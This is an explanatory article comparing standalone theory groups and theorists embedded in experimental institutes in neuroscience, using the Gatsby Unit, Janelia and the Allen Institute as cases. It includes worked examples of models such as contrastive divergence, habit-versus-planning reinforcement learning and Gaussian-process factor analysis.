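# Standalone theory groups and embedded theorists in neuroscience, and the same choice in AI alignment

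## What separates a standalone theory group from theorists inside an experimental institute?

Theoretical neuroscientists use mathematics and computer simulation to try to explain how networks of neurons produce perception, memory and movement. Many trained in physics, mathematics or engineering, and they need data that other people collect. Some funders pay for a separate unit of theorists, such as the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London (UCL), which dates from 1998. Others hire theorists into institutes that mainly run experiments, such as the Janelia Research Campus near Washington, DC, and the Allen Institute in Seattle. People who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, face a similar choice between independent organisations and the companies that train the most advanced models.

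### What a theorist does

Take a neuron in the visual part of the brain whose activity depends on the tilt of a bar on a screen. An experimenter shows the bar at several angles and counts the neuron's spikes, the brief electrical pulses by which neurons signal. A theorist looks for an equation that gives the firing rate r at any angle θ, for instance

r(θ) = r₀ + A · exp(−(θ − θ₀)² / 2σ²)

Here θ₀ is the angle that draws the strongest response, r₀ is the background rate, A is the height of the peak above that background and σ sets the width of the curve. Suppose the fit gives a peak at 90°, a background of 2 spikes a second, a height of 30 and a width of 20° (invented but plausible numbers). The equation then gives a rate of 32 spikes a second at 90° and about 20 at 110°. It also predicts a rate of about 28 at 100°, an angle the experimenter never showed. If the neuron fires 12 times a second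 at that angle, the model is wrong. Theorists also build richer models of this kind. CATNIP Lab, a computational neuroscience group, makes probabilistic models that predict a neuron's spikes from stimuli and behaviour.

The bar equation describes the neuron's response without explaining it. *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience* (Levenstein, Alvarez and colleagues, 2020) sorts models by the problem researchers use them to solve, and the bar equation would be a "what" model in that scheme. A "how" model derives the response from the neuron's parts. One simple ingredient is an equation for the voltage V across the membrane of a resting cell, τ dV/dt = −V + V_rest. After a disturbance, the voltage drifts back towards its resting value, closing about 63% of the remaining gap in each interval τ. By adding currents from other cells and a threshold for firing, a theorist can check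 whether a proposed wiring diagram yields the bar curve. The classic "how" model is the Hodgkin-Huxley model, four coupled differential equations that together produce the shape of a spike. A "why" model starts from a goal, which the theorist writes as a function to maximise. The theorist then works out the best possible design and compares the real cell with it. Light detection in the retina is close to optimal by this standard, though Levenstein and colleagues warn that evolution does not guarantee an optimum.

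The type of model determines which experiments can test it. A "how" model predicts what will happen if an experimenter silences one of the neuron's inputs, but the bar equation does not.

Theorists also devise methods of data analysis, and this work has grown with the size of recordings. In *Theoretical neuroscience*, the Gatsby Charitable Foundation, which funds the Gatsby Unit, hopes that theorists will propose which features of a pattern of activity matter and that experimenters will then test the proposals by disturbing those features alone. Janelia wants theorists for a more practical reason, which is that its instruments produce very large data sets. Its *Computation and Theory Labs* presents theory, modelling and analysis as ways to decide which experiments to do next and to understand the results.

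How close theorists need to be to a laboratory depends on the stage of their work and how detailed their models are. According to Levenstein and colleagues, experiments are used to ground a theory's assumptions and to judge its explanations. Between those stages, theorists change parts of the model to find out what the theory implies, which requires only a computer. A simulation with realistic cell shapes and ion channels needs extensive calibration and can be badly wrong if one parameter is missing or inaccurate. The Hopfield network, a well-known model of memory, reduces each neuron to a unit with two states, so it cannot predict cellular detail but is less affected by errors about it. A theorist who builds detailed simulations therefore has more to gain from working beside a laboratory than one who builds models as abstract as the Hopfield network.

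### Why placement became a question

In the early 1990s neuroscience had many experimenters and few theorists. Anthony Movshon, a neuroscientist at New York University, recalls in The Transmitter's *Long-standing theoretical neuroscience fellowship program loses financial support* how a colleague described the problem. In a mature field, the colleague said, theorists tell experimenters what to measure, while in an immature one "experimentalists tell theorists what to model". Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory remembers a different complaint from that decade, that theorists had lost touch with experimental data.

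These complaints call for opposite remedies. If experimenters are setting the theorists' agenda, theorists need money and colleagues of their own. The Gatsby Unit leaned towards this approach. Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit* describes a "critical mass of theoreticians" who would work closely with one another and with UCL's other neuroscientists. If theorists do not know the data, they should work next to the people who collect it. The Sloan-Swartz fellowships, which began in 1994, tried this by placing physicists and mathematicians in experimental laboratories.

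### Five features that separate the designs

A standalone theory group is made up of theorists and has its own money, leadership and hiring, but no experimental laboratories. An embedded theorist works inside a host institute whose main business is experiments. The two arrangements differ in who pays, who hires and promotes, who chooses the problem, who controls the data, and where people sit. In a fully standalone group, the theorists or their funder decide all of these except who controls the data, while a fully embedded theorist's host decides all five.

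| Feature | Gatsby Unit | Janelia | Allen Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Gatsby Charitable Foundation, through core funding | Howard Hughes Medical Institute; almost no outside grants | Paul Allen's gifts, plus government, foundation and private funds |
| Who hires and promotes | The Unit's own leadership, within UCL | The campus; terms of up to ten years | The institute; three-year terms for fellows |
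| Who chooses the problem | The Unit, with oversight from a scientific board | Group leaders, within areas the campus selects | The institute, through a few large projects; fellows have more latitude |
| Who controls the data | Experimenters outside the Unit | Mostly the campus laboratories that record them | The institute, which releases them publicly |
| Where people sit | Together, in an experimental centre's building | On a campus of mainly experimental laboratories | Inside the institute, in a theory group or across projects |

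The Gatsby Unit and Janelia both spare their theorists much of the usual work of applying for grants, though in different ways. The Unit's core funding covers researchers, facilities, support staff and overheads. Gatsby Charitable Foundation's *Neuroscience* credits the charity's long-term approach with letting researchers take on riskier work, though this is a funder's opinion of its own method. The funding comes with a review every five years, and the Unit passed its fourth in 2021, according to Gatsby Charitable Foundation's *Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit*.

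Janelia belongs to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American research charity, and funds its laboratories internally. Janelia's *Grants, Fellowships, and Awards* forbids its researchers to apply for grants from governments, companies or other non-profits, unless the money starts after they leave. They also may not be listed as unpaid consultants on someone else's government application. A theorist at Janelia therefore spends no time applying for grants to support work there, but cannot use outside money to keep a project going if Janelia loses interest in it.

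Janelia has no tenure, and its group leaders run small laboratories for fixed terms that are short by university standards. Its recent call for leaders in computation and theory offered up to ten years with a review at five, and two paid scientists at first and four after the review. In *Looking back and looking forward at Janelia*, Gerald Rubin, then the campus's executive director, and Erin O'Shea, then HHMI's president, defend these arrangements and add that hiring, reviews and resource decisions give explicit credit for intellectual contributions to joint work. That rule matters especially to theorists, because their best idea may become the design of somebody else's experiment.

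It is harder to say who chooses the problems. HHMI picked Janelia's first research areas, neural circuits and imaging, and in 2019 Rubin and O'Shea announced that future areas would each run for fifteen years before being replaced. They exempted computation and theory from this timetable because, they argued, theorists, like tool-builders, supply infrastructure for whatever the campus studies next. But Janelia's advertisement for Theory Fellows, who hold three-year posts, described more than a service role. It asked them to start collaborations with experimental groups and to test their own ideas by guiding new experiments. Movshon's colleague also wanted theory to guide experiments, though here the experimental institute employs the theorist.

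The Allen Institute organises its work around projects. In *Big Science, Team Science & Open Science to Understand Mouse Cortex*, Koch (2016), then its president, described 310 staff, a $75 million budget for that year and a handful of large projects under a ten-year programme. GeekWire reported that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen had given $500 million by then, and INCF's *Allen Institute for Brain Science* also lists government, foundation and private funds. In *Big Science, Team Science, and Open Science for Neuroscience*, Koch and Jones liken the institute to a large physics project and contrast it with institutions built around individual professors. The institute now calls its largest programmes "accelerators", a term Dinnel uses in *Charting a brand revolution* for large initiatives with multidisciplinary teams.

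The Allen Institute departs furthest from the usual pattern in how it controls data. Boing Boing's *Why did it take a private foundation to do public science right?* (2016) relays Mark Humphries's argument that publicly funded scientists withhold their data because they need the next paper to win the next grant. The Allen Institute instead sets its staff targets for milestones, rigour and quality. It releases recordings once they pass quality checks, which Koch said was several years before the matching publications. Theorists outside the institute can therefore download the same files as those who work there.

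Access to data does not let a theorist decide what gets recorded. The institute's early recordings of mouse visual cortex used a fixed set of stimuli, including drifting and static gratings, natural scenes and film clips. A theorist could fit something like the bar equation to the grating data, but could not check it at an angle that was not shown. In 2018 the institute partly addressed this with a scheme called OpenScope. As Medical Xpress (2018) described it, outside researchers propose experiments on the visual system, a committee reviews the proposals, and Allen staff run the chosen ones and hand over the results. Allen Institute's *Neural dynamics* still lists the scheme among the institute's programmes.

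OpenScope separates features that the two pure designs keep together. An outsider chooses the problem, while the institute owns the instruments and employs everyone who handles the mice. Two fellowships divide these features differently. Under the Allen Institute's *Studio D3 Fellowship*, recent PhDs from quantitative fields work for the institute for three years and can explore their own computational questions, as long as these serve its programmes. Shea-Brown's *Shanahan Fellowship at Allen Institute / UW* (2025) advertises a fellowship whose holders work for the Allen Institute and choose one mentor there and another at the University of Washington.

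Even the Gatsby Unit is not standalone in every respect. Its independence lies in its funding and leadership much more than in its location. Since 2015 it has been in the middle of the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, an experimental institute at UCL, with laboratories close by. The two share a funder, the Gatsby Charitable Foundation, which pays for the centre together with Wellcome, another charity, according to Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *About SWC*. One of the Unit's group leaders, Andrew Saxe, holds his post jointly with the centre, and Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Joint GCNU and SWC Research Fellow in Neuroscience* (2019) offered a fellowship across both.

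"Standalone" and "embedded" are the ends of a range, and an institution can be near one end in how it funds theorists and near the other in where they work. "Theorist" also covers several kinds of work. Janelia's list of computation and theory laboratories includes groups that write image-analysis software and at least one that trains mice in virtual reality, while several of the Gatsby Unit's professors work on machine learning. Comparing only headcounts or numbers of papers would therefore mix different kinds of work.

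### What counts as yield

Funders tend to judge success by the results their own design makes easy to count. The Swartz Foundation's *Sloan-Swartz Centers for Theoretical Neurobiology* points to new research themes and to fellows who got posts in university departments. Rubin and O'Shea stress tools, such as fluorescent dyes that went to more than 900 laboratories. They also propose a "deletion test" of whether Janelia did work that nobody else would have done in the same period. They were confident that it did, but they were judging an institution they ran, and they acknowledged that the importance of its tools would take another decade to become clear.

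A fair comparison has to count four kinds of output separately. The first is theories, meaning ideas that other scientists go on to use in explaining the brain. Levenstein and colleagues would judge a theory by its usefulness, which depends on which problems it solves and how easily and how well it solves them. The second is tested predictions, which count only if somebody ran an experiment that could have contradicted them. A model that reproduces recordings its author has already seen does not qualify, however good the fit. The third is methods and tools, including statistical techniques and software, judged by whether people outside the group that made them use them. The fourth is trained people, judged by what they went on to do, including work in other fields.

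No common scale exists for comparing these contributions. A standalone group could produce an influential theory that no experiment decisively tests for twenty years, while an embedded theorist might spend those years improving a hundred experiments without naming any theory.

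## What did the Gatsby Unit do with its independence?

In January 1998 the Gatsby Charitable Foundation promised UCL £10 million for a unit that would build mathematical models of the brain. Hinde reported in *Pounds 10m centre to unlock brain's secrets* (1998) that four researchers had already agreed to join. Geoffrey Hinton, a British specialist in artificial neural networks, would come back from Toronto to lead the unit, and Peter Dayan would join from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The other two were Zoubin Ghahramani, also from Toronto, and Li Zhaoping, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. All four were theorists, and the unit had no experimental laboratories.

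The gift covered ten years. When the unit opened later in 1998, Times Higher Education described its work as "highly theoretical research" and noted that David Sainsbury, who had set up the charity, was now the government's science minister. Hinton told the journalist Helen Hague that he had left Britain in 1982 because hardly anyone there could simply study how the brain computes. "You had to pretend to be doing something else," he said. The new money came without pressure for quick applications, and he thought company money could bring more of that pressure than ordinary university funding. He wanted a learning method that would work in large networks as well as small ones and would find the structure in images without a teacher to label them.

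The January announcement also promised that the unit would give "theoretical support" to UCL's experimental groups. This is a different job from the one Hinton described, because a theorist who supports experimenters works largely on their questions. With ten years of secure funding, the founders could decide how much support to give.

### A small unit with a changing staff

Times Higher Education reported that the unit would employ 100 scientists, but no published count has come close to that. In 2005 the unit, funded by the Gatsby Charitable Foundation, had 26 people: four faculty members, seven postdoctoral researchers, twelve research students and three support staff. It later grew to about 35. The foundation now gives a figure of about 50, including students and support staff, though in its anniversary history the figure is 60.

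The original budget of £10 million over ten years could not have paid for 100 scientists, since that is £10,000 a year each, well short of a salary. Divided among the 26 people at the unit in 2005, it comes to about £38,000 a year each.

The unit was small, and most of its founders left. Hinton soon went back to Toronto, and Dayan was director by 2005. An older page on David Sainsbury's website lists Dayan as director and four other faculty members: Peter Latham, Maneesh Sahani, Yee Whye Teh and Arthur Gretton. None of the four was a founder. The charity funded the unit rather than particular scientists, so the unit could replace almost all of its faculty and carry on.

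UCL advertised for a new director in early 2017. The director could recruit scientists, manage the other faculty and allocate money and space, but answered to UCL's leadership and increasingly had to coordinate resources with the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, whose building the unit had joined. Sahani holds the post today, according to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Asking hard questions* (2026). He did postdoctoral work at the unit, joined its faculty in 2004 and became a UCL professor in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *Maneesh Sahani, Ph.D*. A theorist has therefore led the unit from the start.

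### A learning rule that needed no neurons

Hinton made progress on his aim within a few years. *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (Hinton, 2002) described a fast way to train a network called a restricted Boltzmann machine. The network has a layer of visible units, which hold the pixels of an image, and a layer of hidden units, which come to represent features such as a piece of a pen stroke. Each unit is on or off. Every visible unit has a weighted connection to every hidden unit, and units in the same layer are not connected.

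The weights give every possible image a probability. Training should make real images more probable, but probabilities must add up to one, so the probability of other images has to fall. An image of 256 black-or-white pixels has 2²⁵⁶ possible versions, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros, and no computer can go through them all. An older rule gets round this by sampling. It changes the weight w between visible unit i and hidden unit j as follows:

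Δwᵢⱼ = ε (⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩_data − ⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩_model)

Here s is 1 if a unit is on and 0 if it is off, and ε is a small number that sets the speed of learning. The data average is the share of cases in which both units are on when the network receives real images. The model average is the same share when the network generates images. To measure the model average, a programmer has to update each layer from the other, in turn, until their statistics settle. This takes a long time, and the samples vary so much that they can hide the difference between the two averages, which the rule depends on.

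Hinton stopped after a single round:

1. Put a real image on the visible units.
2. Switch each hidden unit on or off at random, with a probability that depends on its weighted input.
3. Use the hidden units to reconstruct the image.
4. Work out the hidden units again from the reconstruction.
5. Change each weight by Δwᵢⱼ = ε (⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩_data − ⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩_reconstruction).

Suppose a pixel and a feature are on together in 60% of real images and 45% of reconstructions (invented numbers). If ε is 0.1, the weight between them rises by 0.1 × (0.60 − 0.45) = 0.015, which makes the two more likely to be on together in the next reconstruction. Once the two percentages match, the weight stops changing on average.

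The rule approximately minimises a quantity that Hinton named contrastive divergence:

KL(P⁰‖P^∞) − KL(P¹‖P^∞)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. P⁰ is the distribution of real images, P¹ is the distribution of the one-round reconstructions, and P^∞ is the distribution of images the network would generate after running for a very long time. If one round of updating leaves the statistics of the images unchanged, the network has normally learned them. But Hinton pointed out that a network that changes its images very slowly will score well even if its model is poor, so the programmer has to prevent this, for instance by limiting the size of the weights.

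The rule is only approximate because Hinton left out a term that is hard to compute. He defended the omission with simulations instead of a proof. In 100,000 tiny networks, each with eight visible and four hidden units, a single update almost always reduced the contrastive divergence. In another 1,000 networks, the update made the training data less probable in only two.

Hinton then trained networks on scanned handwritten digits. A system with separate networks for the ten digits misclassified 1.1% of test images, compared with 5.1% for a method that copies the label of the most similar training image. He warned that the 1.1% figure was too favourable because he had used the test images to choose among several network designs.

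None of this work required recordings from a brain. Hinton suggested that such networks were interesting candidates for biological perception because they can infer the features behind an image very quickly. Some of the learned features also had a bright centre and a dark surround, like the preferred stimuli of cells early in the visual system, but he did not compare them with real cells. A fair comparison between designs should therefore count contrastive divergence as a method, used mainly in machine learning. Researchers later trained restricted Boltzmann machines with it and stacked them into deeper networks, although the 2002 digit system already had two hidden layers, trained one after the other.

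The unit's funding may have helped. Hinton's list of papers at the University of Toronto includes a 1999 Gatsby report on "maximizing contrastive likelihood", which he replaced in 2000. The 2002 article explains that an objective of that name is flawed because a network can get a perfect score by treating all images as equally probable. Hinton apparently spent part of his time in London on a version he had to abandon, which is easier to do without a short grant to justify. But he had brought the problem from Toronto and might have solved it there.

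### Explaining other laboratories' rats

Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Dayan wanted to explain the brain, and they began with experiments that other laboratories had published. In these experiments, a researcher trains a hungry rat to press a lever that drops a food pellet into a tray, and then to fetch the pellet. Next the researcher makes the food unattractive, for instance by pairing it with illness. Finally the researcher gives the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers food, so the rat cannot learn anything new about the food. Moderately trained rats now press much less, but rats that were trained for a long time keep pressing even though they no longer want the food.

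Psychologists call the flexible behaviour goal-directed and the stubborn kind habitual. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, published by Daw, Niv and Dayan in 2005, described both in terms of reinforcement learning, the mathematical theory of learning from rewards. A planning system, which they associated with the prefrontal cortex, works out the consequences of an action step by step. Suppose it estimates a 0.8 chance that a press releases food and a 0.9 chance that going to the tray then secures it, and that the food is worth 1. The value of pressing is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.72. If illness cuts the food's worth to 0.1, the value of pressing falls at once to 0.072. A habit system, which they placed in the dorsolateral striatum, a deeper region, stores only the result, 0.72. That number stays the same until the rat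 presses again and finds out what follows.

In the model, the chance of choosing an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where β sets how strongly the animal favours the better option. With β at 5 and one alternative worth nothing, a rat using the planning system presses 97% of the time before the illness and 59% afterwards, while a rat using the habit system presses 97% of the time both before and after.

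The two systems can disagree about a value, and Daw and colleagues proposed using the more certain estimate when they do. Each system in their model keeps a distribution of possible values for Q, and the variance of that distribution measures the system's uncertainty. Early in training the planning system is more certain, because it applies each new experience immediately to every step that leads to the food. The habit system learns an early step only from its stored value for the next one, so the value of pressing the lever is slow to reflect what the rat learns about the food. But each step of the planning system's calculation adds some error, however much training the rat has had.

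The table works this through with invented variances. Lever pressing is two steps from the food and entering the tray is one.

| Source of uncertainty | Lever press, early in training | Lever press, late in training | Entering the tray, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning: limited experience | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Planning: errors in calculation | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Planning: total | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.007 |
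| Habit: total | 0.035 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| System that controls the action | Planning | Habit | Planning |

With long training, the lever press becomes a habit in the model while the final step to the tray is still planned, as in the rat experiments. The model also explains why rats with two actions and two kinds of food stay sensitive to a change in the food's value even after long training. Their experience is spread over more possibilities, so the habit system never gets enough data to become more certain than the planning system. The effects of brain damage also fit the model. Rats that lose the dopamine supply to the dorsolateral striatum stay flexible after long training, and damage to parts of the prefrontal cortex makes even moderately trained rats inflexible.

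All these findings predate the model, so the 2005 paper offered a theory but no tested prediction. Daw and colleagues aimed to explain the general pattern, not to fit exact numbers. Some of the evidence was also thin. The tray result, for example, was statistically significant only when the experimenters combined several groups of rats.

The paper by Daw and colleagues did make testable predictions, though testing them would require a rat laboratory. When a food becomes less valuable to them, some rats have to taste it again before they stop working for it. The standard explanation was that tasting teaches them the food's new value. Daw and colleagues argued instead that tasting makes the planning system more certain, which lets it take over from habit. If so, rats without a working habit system should not need to taste the food again.

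The unit's core funding did not pay for all of this work. Daw held a Royal Society fellowship, Niv had her own fellowship and a second affiliation at the Hebrew University, and a European Union project also contributed. Janelia's rules on outside grants would have barred much of that support.

### A neighbour's scanner

The rat experimenters had not set out to measure uncertainty, so their data could not show whether a brain compares uncertainties. A theorist who works with experimenters from the start can choose the task. Daw, Dayan and colleagues did this in a 2006 study with Ray Dolan's brain-imaging group at UCL, whose scanners were on the same London square as the unit.

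Volunteers chose repeatedly among four slot machines on a screen while a scanner tracked their brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The payoffs drifted, so the best machine early on might be a poor one later, and volunteers could find out only by trying the others. They therefore had to keep choosing between playing the machine that seemed best and gathering information about the rest.

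The learning model estimates each machine's payoff from the player's experience. After a machine pays r, the model updates its estimate V for that machine by the rule V ← V + κ(r − V), where κ is larger when the estimate is more uncertain. To use invented numbers again, if V is 60, the machine pays 70 and κ is 0.3, the new estimate is 63. The researchers therefore had an estimate, before every choice, of what each machine seemed worth to the player. They could call a choice exploitation if the player took the machine with the highest estimate, and exploration otherwise.

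According to the review *Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex*, an area at the very front of the brain became particularly active when players passed over the best option in order to explore. A later imaging study with drugs, *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making*, used the 2006 classification of choices and again found markedly different brain activity for the two kinds of choice.

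The learning model made the discovery possible by dividing the players' choices into two groups, which nobody could have done reliably from the choices alone. It did not predict where in the brain exploration would show up. Brain scans also cannot show that the area causes exploration, since activity there may simply accompany it.

Later researchers tested that by interfering with the area. In *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration*, Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson (2017) used magnetic pulses to inhibit it on the right side of the head. People then did less directed exploration, in which they seek out information, but their random exploration did not change. Timokhov, Timashkov and Zinchenko (2025) instead passed a weak electric current through the scalp and reported no effect on such choices in *No effect of preliminarily simulated cathodal HD-tDCS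 on the frontopolar cortex*. The current may have been too weak to change the area's activity enough, so the second result casts doubt on the first but does not refute it.

This was the kind of exchange with UCL's experimenters promised in the 1998 announcement, although the experimenters supported the theorists at least as much as the theorists supported them. The link lasted, and by 2017 Dolan chaired the scientific advisory board that oversees the unit, according to UCL's advertisement for a director. Experimenters therefore had some say in the unit, even though it was independent of laboratories.

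### Experiments that need only a screen

Li Zhaoping could test her main theory without a scanner or animals. Her theory is that the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, computes which part of a scene will attract attention before the viewer has decided to look for anything. Most researchers had placed that function in brain areas that process visual signals after V1.

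The mechanism relies on a known property of V1. A cell that responds most to horizontal bars responds less when nearby cells of the same type are active. In a display of many horizontal bars and one vertical bar, the horizontal cells suppress each other, while the vertical cell is suppressed much less. Suppose each cell fires 20 times a second for a bar shown alone, and suppression reduces this to 8 for the horizontal cells but only to 18 for the vertical cell (illustrative numbers). Attention goes to the place with the highest response, which is the vertical bar. The same holds for colour, direction of movement or any other feature that V1 cells distinguish.

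One of those features can be used to test whether V1 directs attention. Many V1 cells respond mainly to one eye, but later areas largely lose that information, and people generally cannot tell which eye an image reaches. If V1 directs attention, an item shown to the left eye among items shown to the right eye should still attract attention.

Li Zhaoping ran this experiment herself, with displays that sent different images to the two eyes. Viewers searched for a bar with an odd tilt. An item that differed from the others only in which eye received it drew their attention and slowed the search, though they could not see anything special about it. The result is strong evidence because the prediction was surprising and followed directly from the theory, but it is indirect because she measured behaviour and inferred V1's role. She would still have needed an experimental laboratory to record from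 V1 cells.

### A method for recordings made in California

Sahani's best-known contribution in this period was Gaussian-process factor analysis, a tool for analysing recordings. He developed it with Byron Yu and Krishna Shenoy's laboratory at Stanford University, which recorded many neurons at once in monkeys as they reached for targets. They published it in 2009.

The method deals with noise. One neuron's spikes in one trial are so irregular that experimenters usually average over many repetitions. The average hides whatever differed between trials, such as a moment of hesitation. Factor analysis uses the other neurons instead. It assumes that a few hidden factors drive the whole population:

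yₜ = C xₜ + d + noise

Here yₜ lists the activity of every neuron at time t, xₜ lists the values of a much smaller set of hidden factors, C gives how strongly each factor influences each neuron, and d gives each neuron's average activity. If 100 neurons share five factors, the method replaces 100 noisy numbers at each moment with five that are more reliable.

Ordinary factor analysis treats each moment separately, so the factors can jump about. The 2009 method assumes that they change smoothly. As *Probabilistic Encoding Models for Multivariate Neural Data* sets out, it does so with a formula for how strongly the values of a factor at two times, t₁ and t₂, should vary together:

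K(t₁, t₂) = σ_f² exp(−(t₁ − t₂)² / 2τ²) + σ_n² δ(t₁, t₂)

The constant τ sets how fast a factor can change, σ_f² sets the size of its smooth changes, and the last term adds a little independent noise at each moment. With τ at 100 milliseconds and ignoring the noise, the correlation between a factor's values at two moments is 0.98 when they are 20 milliseconds apart, 0.61 at 100 milliseconds and 0.01 at 300. The computer estimates C, d and the time constants from the recordings. It can then draw each trial as a smooth path that shows how the population's activity developed. Earlier approaches smoothed the spikes before looking for shared factors, so the smoothing ignored what the neurons had in common.

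Other laboratories adopted the method. *Distinct neural networks for the volitional control of vocal and manual actions*, an experimental study of monkeys, used it to compare how brain activity developed before a voluntary call and before a hand response. The study reduced the activity of 180 neurons to eight factors, but it had to combine neurons recorded at different times. The resulting paths can show typical differences between calls and hand movements, though not how the neurons coordinated in a single trial, which the method was invented to show.

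The partnership with Shenoy shows that a standalone unit does not need a laboratory next door, since researchers can send each other recordings as files and new statistical methods as software. Theorists still need an experimenter who will share data before anyone knows whether the method works. Experimenters are easier to persuade when a technique improves their own analysis than when a theory might require a year of new experiments.

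### The people it trained, and DeepMind

The unit also trains theorists. Students in its four-year PhD programme take first-year courses in machine learning and in theoretical and systems neuroscience, and can then do research in either field or both, according to its *Call for applications* for 2026. In its earlier years the unit had between twelve and fifteen students at a time. At that size, a four-year programme produces only three or four graduates a year.

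Some people stayed or came back. Sahani went from postdoctoral researcher to director. Teh, whom Hinton thanked for discussions in the 2002 article, later joined the faculty.

The best-known person connected with the unit is Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company Google DeepMind. He took his doctorate at UCL's Institute of Neurology. Academia Europaea's *Demis Hassabis* lists a postdoctoral fellowship in 2009 and 2010 that he held jointly at the Gatsby Unit, MIT and Harvard. He met Shane Legg at the unit, and in September 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. The company was not founded at the unit, though some web pages state that it was.

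The Gatsby Charitable Foundation counts Hassabis as an alumnus, and he spoke at the unit's 21st birthday event in 2019. Including him is fair because the 1998 plan listed artificial intelligence as one of the unit's main subjects. The unit hired people from both neuroscience and machine learning, which made such a meeting more likely there than in an ordinary department of either field. But one meeting, however large its consequences, is little evidence of how well the unit trains people. Judging that would require knowing what became of all its graduates, including those who left research, and comparing them with students of similar ability who trained in experimental laboratories.

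## What did theorists do inside Janelia?

Daw, Niv and Dayan could suggest a test of their theory of habit, but another laboratory would have had to train the rats. At Janelia, a theorist with such an idea works on the same campus as people who train animals, record from neurons and build microscopes. Janelia's own history traces the plan for the campus to a 1999 conversation between Tom Cech, HHMI's incoming president, and the geneticist Gerald Rubin. HHMI's reasons for building it had little to do with theory. Its leaders believed that too few scientists were building new instruments and that experienced scientists had too few places where they could still do experiments themselves.

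### A design copied from two laboratories

"Every idea we have here, I can tell you who we stole it from," Rubin said in Harvard Magazine's *The Janelia Experiment*, soon after the campus opened in 2006. He took most of them from Bell Labs, the AT&T laboratory that developed the transistor, and the Medical Research Council Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, England. The Cambridge laboratory never had more than 250 scientists and support staff, yet Janelia's *Models of Inspiration* counts eight Nobel Prizes for discoveries made there between 1950 and 1980. Both laboratories had small groups, leaders who did their own experiments, internal funding, good shared facilities and little tenure, and both rewarded cooperation. But HHMI was copying laboratories that had succeeded, and others with the same features may have failed.

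Rubin cited sociological research that people have meaningful dealings with no more than about 20 others. A scientist in a group of 20 would therefore have no attention left for other groups, so Janelia capped groups at six. According to Rubin and O'Shea, its 41 laboratories had 190 people between them by 2019, fewer than five each. A leader with so few staff often has to look for missing skills in another laboratory.

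HHMI was stricter about outside funding than some of the institutes it studied. The Carnegie embryology department in Baltimore got half its funds from outside, and Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory got about 80%. Rubin argued that the rules and deadlines of outside grants make it hard to work across disciplines.

Janelia's terms of employment were also meant to encourage cooperation. At the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, nearly every group leader has to leave after nine years, however good their work, and people there believe this reduces competition and increases cooperation. Janelia followed the idea only in part. It offered its first 24 group leaders five-year renewable appointments, and by 2019 senior leaders had seven-year terms that it could renew once. Reviews decide who stays, and departing leaders compete for a "transfer ticket" that lets them take HHMI funding to another institution.

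Rubin and O'Shea acknowledged that Janelia's rule on credit for joint work has limits. Nearly all Janelia scientists eventually leave, and outside employers usually judge them by their position in author lists. A theorist who spends five years as fourth author on papers about other people's experiments may pass Janelia's review but still struggle to find the next job.

### Ten laboratories and six fellows

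Janelia lists ten computation and theory laboratories. Some write image-analysis software, including the one run by Stephan Saalfeld, who headed the whole group in 2024. Others are closer to theory in the usual sense. Sandro Romani's laboratory studies how circuits in the hippocampus and cortex store and update information, and Ann Hermundstad's looks for efficient strategies that animals use to make sense of their surroundings. Srinivas Turaga works where AI and neuroscience overlap.

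The Theory Fellows are more junior, and some have only just finished a doctorate. Janelia lists six current fellows and has closed applications. Each fellow has one or more of the computation and theory group leaders as mentors but is expected to develop their own research plan. Among the current fellows, Michele Nardin studies how the body's internal needs shape behaviour, and Ling-Qi Zhang studies how animals use the structure of their environment to solve problems efficiently.

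Fellows can propose an experiment, but the leader of an experimental laboratory has to agree to it, and that is a large commitment for a lab with only a handful of staff. Three years is also a short time to learn about an animal, persuade an experimenter and wait for data.

### Learning a place in one lap

One of the campus's best-known joint results is about the hippocampus, a part of the brain that many forms of memory depend on. Some of its neurons, called place cells, each fire when an animal is in a particular spot, the cell's place field. Neuroscientists wanted to know how a cell acquires its field.

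The usual answer started from a rule that the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949. If one neuron repeatedly helps make another fire, the synapse (the junction between them) gets stronger. In the standard version, the two neurons have to be active within tens of milliseconds of each other, and this has to happen dozens of times. But an animal can learn where something happened from a single visit, and the events it needs to connect may be seconds apart.

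In *Behavioral time scale synaptic plasticity underlies CA1 place fields*, Bittner, Milstein and colleagues (2017) recorded from inside single neurons while mice ran laps on a treadmill. They chose neurons that had been silent for at least five minutes. In 7 of the 27 cells, a plateau potential, which is a large and unusually long rise in voltage, occurred naturally. In the other 20, the experimenters produced one by injecting current. Afterwards the cell had a place field, which in the natural cases took an average of only 1.4 laps with a plateau to form. The field began at places the mouse had passed almost four seconds before the plateau, when the neuron was not firing.

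The team could check the timing using the mice's running speed. A rule that works over 20 milliseconds would strengthen inputs from 2 mm of track in a mouse running at 10 cm a second and 8 mm in one running at 40 cm a second, a difference too small to matter. A rule that works over 2.5 seconds would strengthen inputs from 25 cm and 100 cm. Bittner and colleagues found that mice that ran faster during the laps with plateaus got wider fields, and the slope of the relationship was 2.5 seconds. Once a field had formed, its width no longer depended on speed.

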